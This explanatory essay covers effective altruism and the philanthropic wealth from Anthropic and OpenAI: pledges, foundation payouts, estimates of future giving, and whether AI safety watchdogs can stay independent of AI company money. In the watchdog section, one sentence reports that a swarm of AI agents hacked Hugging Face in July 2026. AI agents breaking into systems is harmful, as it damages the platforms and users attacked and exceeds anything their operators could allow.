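### Whether poverty is the public face of an AI movement

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, made a more serious accusation in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). Gleiberman argues that the public and new recruits always heard about global poverty and effective giving, while a core group pursued an agenda centred on AI and the long-term future, which came from Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In Gleiberman's account, this agenda was "hidden in plain sight" from the beginning, and observers who thought the movement had suddenly turned to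 AI around 2022 had missed it. The evidence is mostly what effective altruists wrote to one another on blogs and forums.

Defenders often reply that AI was present from the start, which is also Gleiberman's premise. The 2014 survey confirms this, since 41% of members supported work on AI risk and more of them had first heard of the movement on LessWrong than anywhere else. The two sides dispute whether anyone concealed AI's presence and whether the concern for poverty was real.

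The concern for poverty was clearly real. The movement sent half its money to global health, and its members reported giving four times as much to poverty as to AI when nobody was checking. They would not have done this if global health were a cover. Even the most engaged survey respondents in 2024 wanted nearly 30% of resources to go to people in need today.

Gleiberman's point about two levels has better support. Pedersen and Moss found that highly engaged members would give 38.9% of resources to long-term causes and 29.6% to near-term help for people, while less engaged members would give 29.7% to long-term causes and 45.8% to near-term help. Rethink Priorities reported that in 2019, 57% of respondents who had changed cause had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, each about a quarter of all respondents. This suggests that someone who joined to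 fund malaria nets had a fair chance of later moving to AI.

The same pattern would appear if people had heard the arguments and changed their minds, as Karnofsky did. It would also appear if those who cared only about poverty tended to stop attending meetings where everyone talked about AI. The surveys can't separate these explanations from deliberate recruitment, because they don't follow the people who left.

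Whether donors were misled depends on the donor. People who gave to GiveWell's funds or the Against Malaria Foundation paid for health programmes, whatever the staff of other organisations thought about AI. Donation pages list causes by name, so donors who chose malaria funded work on malaria. Moskovitz and Tuna, who provided most of the AI money, knew what they were funding. The charge is strongest for people who supported the movement itself, such as its local groups, career advice or central organisations, in the belief that this would mainly produce more help for the poor. In the 2020 survey, 17% of those who said where they gave had supported such organisations, giving about $331,000 in total. Volunteers who gave their time could make the same complaint.

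For those donors, the fact that the information was public is only a partial defence. Anyone who looked could find Karnofsky's posts and the survey results online, but an organisation asking for money should tell people about a change of direction before they give.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In March 2025 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It thought such systems could plausibly exist by 2030. Its older articles on other problems would stay online. AI had ranked at or near the top of its list of problems for years, but the charity had also been one of the main places where newcomers could compare causes.

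Supporters of global health objected on the EA Forum. Some felt that the announcement hardly acknowledged how it would affect people who had built careers on the charity's earlier advice. Others worried that effective altruism would now be introduced to students as an AI movement, and that those who cared about poverty or animals would go elsewhere before hearing about its other causes.

The surveys support the objectors on one point. Members favour AI and global health equally, so a career service devoted to AI doesn't reflect the movement's balance. But it would be odd for a charity that believes the next five years are decisive to divide its time according to a survey. The service also announced the change publicly, which is what Gleiberman would ask of it.

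Replacing the lost advice is harder. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's team for effective giving and careers, then part of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the movement's growing focus on catastrophic risks was creating challenges for groups working on health and wellbeing. It also said that programmes which help people change career struggle to raise money outside effective altruism, whereas fundraising groups can approach ordinary donors. The team had about $10 million a year and gave about $7 million of it to effective giving organisations. Moore reports that its budget has risen to about $30 million in 2026. That could pay for a good deal of career advice on global health, if the team chooses to fund it.

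### Critics who want money for present harms

Other critics think the AI money itself goes to the wrong problems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that the movement's donors helped to pay for the race to build all-powerful systems while claiming to protect humanity from them. She also argued that AI was already harming people through biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data labelling, and that researchers who studied those harms got far less support.

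The part about priorities is largely correct about Coefficient Giving. Its AI fund exists to address potential catastrophes, and its published totals have no separate line for discrimination or working conditions. Some grants help with both kinds of harm, though this is a side effect of the funder's priorities. For example, a test that shows whether a chatbot will manipulate its users is useful today as well as in a future emergency.

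Coefficient Giving could answer that it looks for neglected problems and that governments, universities and other foundations already work on bias and labour rights. This division of work is reasonable if the catastrophic risks are real, which is mostly what Gebru disputes. Donors who share Gebru's view have little reason to use this field's evaluators, since none claims to look for the best ways to reduce present harms from AI.

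### Health projects for a world with advanced AI

Until recently, effective altruists treated AI and global health as separate budgets with separate experts. In June, *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) invited proposals for global health work that takes transformative AI seriously. The programme expected to give $10–30 million, at most 3% of the commitment to GiveWell.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* describes two ways AI could change what poor countries need. If AI speeds up the design of new medicines, the bottleneck will move to clinical trials, regulation and delivery, and countries without trial sites or a working regulator may wait years for those medicines. AI could also do the work of call centres and software contractors, which would close a route out of poverty and reduce the tax revenue that pays for clinics.

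The projects it suggests vary a good deal in size and ambition:

- For under $100,000, a researcher might map which occupations in poorer countries are most exposed to AI, or work out how cost-effectiveness estimates should change.
- For up to $1 million, a think tank might track jobs, hours and pay every quarter in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation.
- For more than $1 million, a team might help a government redesign cash payments for a time when many people lose work at once.

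The programme excludes work on catastrophic risks, which belongs to the separate AI fund, and tools that use AI to improve health or schooling today, which go through ordinary grants. The quarterly tracker would cover some of the workers Gebru worries about, though it would study their jobs and pay rather than directly improve them.

Coefficient Giving says it will ask the usual global health questions of these proposals: who benefits, by how much, at what cost, and compared with what. Applicants will find these hard to answer because nobody can run a trial of a policy for an economy that doesn't exist yet. Evaluators of these health projects will therefore face much the same problem as evaluators of AI safety research. The safest choices are probably those that would help a country even if AI changes medicine very little, such as better clinical trials and a faster regulator.

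Existing health estimates may also need review. About a third of the benefit GiveWell calculates for bed nets in Uganda is income that children will earn as adults, mostly in the 2040s and later. A net distributed this year prevents deaths from malaria whatever happens with AI, but the income benefit depends on the children's work still paying when they grow up.

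## Donations from the founders and staff of AI companies

Coefficient Giving spent so much on health in 2026 partly because it expects other donors to start giving much larger sums soon. Most of that money is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away a large part of their shares, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated that the pledged shares and the foundation's stake are together worth perhaps $400 billion in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate with the political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk. Charities have received very little of this money so far.

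### How shares become donations

Anthropic matches its employees' pledges of shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. If a long-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million, Anthropic adds $3 million of its own. The employee can move the pledged shares into a donor-advised fund, the kind of account Karnofsky suggested in 2012 to donors who wanted to wait. The employee gets an immediate tax deduction and pays no capital gains tax on the shares, but a charity gets nothing until the employee names it, which might be a week or 20 years later.

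American donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, and ignoring investment growth, nearly a third of a donation would still be in the account after four years. Reich calls these accounts a scandal. The law sets no minimum payout, and the firms that run them earn fees on the money that stays in them. Berger is less worried, because private foundations typically pay out only about 5% a year. Both men were quoting averages, though. Some donors empty their accounts within a few years and others never do, but the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts.

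Many of Anthropic's staff also have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. The New Indian Express reports in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* that roughly half of the company's about 5,300 employees take part in the matching programme.

### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Reports of its value differ widely. KSL gives $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the $1.5–2 trillion range that Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* had reported before the listing. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives just over $1 trillion for the following Tuesday, when the share price had fallen below $83. The fall explains some of the gap, and the rest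 may depend on whether the valuation counts stock options and shares that Anthropic has yet to issue.

Share counts give a safer estimate of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The seven founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have pledged 80% of their equity, which is worth about $113 billion at $83 a share and supports the widely reported figure of $112 billion. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's estimated value tripled in nine months and could fall just as fast.

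UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of the other amounts. The $156 billion total excludes the founders' pledge and uses a price of about $95, while the table uses $83 throughout.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge | 1.36 billion | $113 billion | Promised |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Nearly 850 million | $71 billion | Set aside, in an entity that Anthropic owns |
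| Company matching | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Reserved, but paid only if staff give |
| Staff pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Promised |

Together these make up about 18% of the company, close to Anthropic's figure of "roughly 20%". The total is about $250 billion, if none of the founders' shares are also counted as staff pledges.

The pledge by Anthropic's founders is the largest item and the least secure. Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents that the pledge is not legally binding and that the founders can withdraw it, according to *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. There are reasons to expect them to keep it. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, as a student in 2010, and more than 60 current and former staff have taken its 10% pledge. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy,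 told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

The founders could keep the promise without losing control of Anthropic. They jointly own a company, Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares they give away. A separate trust elects most of the board.

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, rather than an independent charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic has not yet explained who will run it. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises by half, starting at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. The fund might give to ordinary nonprofits or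 directly to particular groups of people, such as workers who have lost jobs.

Some of the money will go to causes that no effective altruist evaluator would rank near the top. Anthropic recently gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and the US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. The company has also set up the Economic Futures Research Fund, which offers $200 million for outside research on subjects such as income support for people who lose their jobs to AI (Anthropic, *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026).

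### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's money is more secure, because a nonprofit already owns it. At the end of 2025 its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

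Nearly all of that went to more than 200 American community groups in a single round of $40.5 million, which the head of another foundation called "an embarrassingly small amount". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the foundation had also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience" (technical ways to reduce the risks of AI), but would not say when it would spend the money.

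Giving sped up in 2026. In May the foundation allocated $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second community round of $50 million, divided among 163 nonprofits. In the July debate, Reich said the foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of the year.

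The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, despite its name, so it has no minimum payout. A private foundation of its size would have to pay out about $8 billion a year, because American law sets a minimum of 5% of assets. Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become one.

In the 1990s, California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after they had put their charitable assets into new foundations, each with its own board. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, shares all but one of its directors with the company, and most of its wealth is OpenAI stock. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, defends the arrangement by saying that the nonprofit will have more to give if the company succeeds. That is true, but holding the stock also gives the directors a charitable reason to want whatever raises its price, even when they are deciding whether a model is safe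 to release.

### An estimate of $37 to $100 billion a year

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published an essay called "The third wave of American philanthropy". It estimated that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year in intended giving, and many charities and funders now plan around those figures. The lower one is a simple product:

giving per year = charitable assets × share spent each year

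Ransohoff put the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, according to The Next Web, and assumed that they would spend 10% a year. At that rate, they would need about $1 trillion in assets to spend $100 billion a year.

The estimate of the assets has held up so far. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion and the Anthropic pledges and matching in the table come to about $346 billion, excluding the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced after the essay appeared. Critics mostly object to the 10% figure.

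| Share spent each year | Where the rate comes from | Giving from $370 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2% | What very rich people usually give | $4.4 billion |
| 5% | Legal minimum for a private foundation | $18.5 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion |
| 20% | Berger's figure for donor-advised funds | $74 billion |

The 1.2% figure comes from Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) supports his view. It cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who found only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently given away at least a tenth of their fortunes each year.

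But the 1.2% is a share of everything rich people own, most of which they never promised to charity, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money intended for it. The lower rate is a fair guide to founders who may change their minds, but a poor one to the OpenAI Foundation, which can't spend its money on personal consumption. If the foundation spent 5% a year and Anthropic's founders and staff gave between 1.2% and 10%, the total would be about $10 billion to $26 billion a year. That is well below Ransohoff's range but at least five times what effective altruist funders moved in 2025.

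Reich thinks the estimate could be far too high or far too low. These donors might leave their money in accounts, as others have. But many of them believe that AI will either make the world enormously rich within 10 or 20 years or bring disaster, and in either case money is worth more to charity now. If they act on that belief, they will spend much faster than Carnegie or Rockefeller did.

Berger thinks the range of possible outcomes is much wider than any single figure suggests, because the outcome depends so heavily on the value of two companies. Even $40 billion a year, about as much as the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025, would raise American charitable giving by less than 10%.

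### Whether watchdogs can depend on this money

AI safety groups test models, advise governments and criticise companies. If Anthropic's staff become the field's largest donors, many of these groups will rely on money whose value depends on a company they are supposed to check. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of the promises in the table by about $2.5 billion, more than the roughly $2 billion Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Grantees can see that their funding depends on Anthropic's share price even if nobody threatens them.

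Donations from Anthropic's staff could complicate outside review of the company's safety claims. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The policy calls for outside bodies to review the company's safety claims and requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the revision, pointed out that many of its employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. The publication Transformer names METR, which tests AI models, as one of the nonprofits the policy brings to mind.

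If "financial interest" means ownership, a reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares meets the rule even if Anthropic's staff provide half its budget. Such a reviewer has far more to lose from a harsh report than somebody with a few thousand dollars of stock. The rule would be stronger if it limited how much of a reviewer's income could come from the company's founders and staff.

There is a good case for taking the money anyway. People who build advanced models see what goes wrong with them months before anyone else, and evaluators have lacked this knowledge since GiveWell first looked at AI in 2010. Philanthropy has also paid for outside expertise that hardly anyone else would fund. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it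 $36 million in November 2025. Berger says this kind of infrastructure would not exist without donors, and that government institutes in Britain and America have struggled to keep their staff.

A donor who knows the risks can still be biased. Anthropic's staff are a selected group, because someone who thought it wrong to build AI systems with these risks would probably not have joined, or would have left. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He may be right that these are the easiest to get adopted, but a shareholder would also prefer them. Transformer expects groups that want to halt or slow AI development, such as MIRI and PauseAI, to get little of the new money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

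A refusal is weak evidence for that accusation, because a funder can turn a group down for many reasons. Some donors also don't fit the pattern. Jaan Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025. Jacob Coxon, one of the former Anthropic staff who have pledged a tenth of their income, has warned publicly that superintelligent AI might escape human control.

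If dependence on these donors softens criticism, it will probably affect groups' choice of questions more than their conclusions. An institute that never asks whether Anthropic should pause can publish honest work for years without offending a donor. An evaluator could look for this by asking how much of a group's income comes from AI company wealth and when the group last published something unwelcome to one of those companies.

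### Safeguards and their gaps

The simplest safeguard is for a group to refuse money from AI laboratories. This stops the laboratories from paying their own critics, but it doesn't cover gifts from employees or from funds that collect their donations. Donors can also give anonymously through a donor-advised fund, so a group may not know whose money it has accepted.

In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They can now criticise Anthropic without losing their own money. But the amount the nonprofit can give away still rises and falls with the value of Anthropic's shares, and because they haven't named the nonprofit, outsiders can't work out which grantees depend on it.

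Selling the shares and investing in something else would break the link. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the OpenAI Foundation to do this, partly in case AI companies lose value. Many of Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares before spring. Buyers have also struggled to find employees willing to sell, reportedly because staff expect the price to rise.

The terms of a grant also matter, because a group that can spend the money as it likes has less to fear from the funder until the grant runs out. PICO California, a member of that coalition, received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation for general support. Its director said the grant came with no unusual limits on campaigning, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. This is encouraging, although OpenAI had also subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including coalition members, during its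 court case with Elon Musk.

Anthropic is also paying for some scrutiny directly. According to its news page, it and the consultancy Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, with evaluators working inside Anthropic. DeVaan, a critic who has studied donations by the very rich, objects to such arrangements in general. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told the Associated Press in a story on Anthropic's charitable plans, carried by Fortune (2026). She wants governments to regulate the companies and do their own research on AI. Berger also doubts that laboratories should regulate themselves, but sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise until governments are ready.

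Even reporting on the subject depends on a few funders. Coefficient Giving supports both Transformer and Asterisk, and each discloses this in its coverage. Disclosure helps, but a watchdog is better protected if it has several large funders who made their money in different ways. A small donor with no AI shares can therefore offer a safety group money that is independent of AI companies, which Anthropic's staff can't.

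### Giving now or waiting

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that a donation does more good before the new money arrives than after. Coefficient Giving later gave much the same argument for its health surge. Berger advises donors with cash to give before the new money arrives, and is doing so himself.

Suppose a dollar given to a field today does 1 unit of good. If the new money arrives, other donors fund the best projects and a later dollar does only 0.25. If it doesn't arrive, a later dollar still does 1. A donor who waits a year and earns 7% can expect

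1.07 × (p × 0.25 + (1 − p) × 1)

where p is the probability that the money arrives. At 50%, waiting is worth 0.67, so giving now does about one and a half times as much good. Waiting comes out ahead only if p is below about 9%.

The answer changes if charities have already expanded in the hope of money that never comes. A reserve could then rescue good projects that were about to close, and a later dollar might do 2 units of good. At a 50% chance, waiting would be worth 1.20, so the donor should wait. Effective altruists saw something similar in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund collapsed with FTX. Charities had relied on its promises, and some later had to return grants. Kaufman thinks Anthropic's donors are safer in one respect, because nobody would reclaim gifts of shares that staff had earned honestly, even if the AI industry crashed.

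Someone who gives to bed nets has good reason to give now, because Coefficient Giving and many of the new donors like the same charities, but someone who wants to fund critics of AI companies has less reason to hurry. A dollar given to those groups in 2028 will do about as much good as one given today if the new donors avoid them.

An Anthropic employee who waits to donate is also betting on one company. Suppose they hold $1 million in shares and intend to give them to safety groups. If AI does well commercially, they will have more to give, but so will all their colleagues, and the field will need their money less. If Anthropic's shares crash, they will have little to give just when other donors have stopped giving. Selling early and giving steadily would avoid both problems, but the employee would miss any further rise in the share price.

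### New organisations or bigger ones

EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund partly so that AI safety would have enough organisations to use the new money. It notes that fellowships and courses already bring people into the field, but very little helps them start organisations. Good founders are scarce, but more people will try if they can raise initial funding quickly. Ransohoff thinks the 12 to 18 months after the essay will largely decide whether enough organisations exist in time.

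Many people who run charities disagree. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that 1.8 million American nonprofits already spend about $600 billion a year in donations, and disputes that they lack the talent or speed to use more. Geneva Global thinks the sector has too many start-ups and pilot projects. It would prefer funders to merge good organisations and expand programmes that already work.

Expanding existing organisations and founding new ones can both be sensible, depending on the cause. Global health has large programmes ready to grow. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, for instance on developing and delivering vaccines for the world's poorest people. Growth still takes preparation. GiveDirectly, for example, sends cash to mobile phones and sells recipients a phone for about $15 if they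 don't have one, so this year it raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones. AI safety has few organisations that could usefully take another $100 million, so founding more seems sensible, provided somebody is willing to close the bad ones.

### Who will choose the grants

Someone also has to choose which projects to fund. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants averaged a little under $800,000 in 2025. At that size, spending $10 billion a year would take about 12,500 grants, more than 60 times as many as that team made.

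Reich says that wealthy donors in Silicon Valley usually want to be effective, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff. In his experience, they can have any two of these, but not all three. Donors can get around this by giving the money to a grantmaker that already has the staff, such as Coefficient Giving, which employs about 180 people. Reich advised the OpenAI Foundation to hire if it wants to give away $100 billion quickly. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease.

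Nobody knows how much of the money will be directed by existing evaluators. Berger expects organisations like his, Coefficient Giving, to guide well under half of the new donors' money, and rejects the idea that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks the advisers who plan their giving may matter more. To help them decide where to give, some Anthropic staff have invited charities to the company's offices.

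These advisers and staff will face the same difficulty as every evaluator of AI organisations, with less time and more money. Reich suggests that donors who can't decide give a substantial part of their money to GiveDirectly or a charity that GiveWell recommends, rather than leave it all in an account while they learn.
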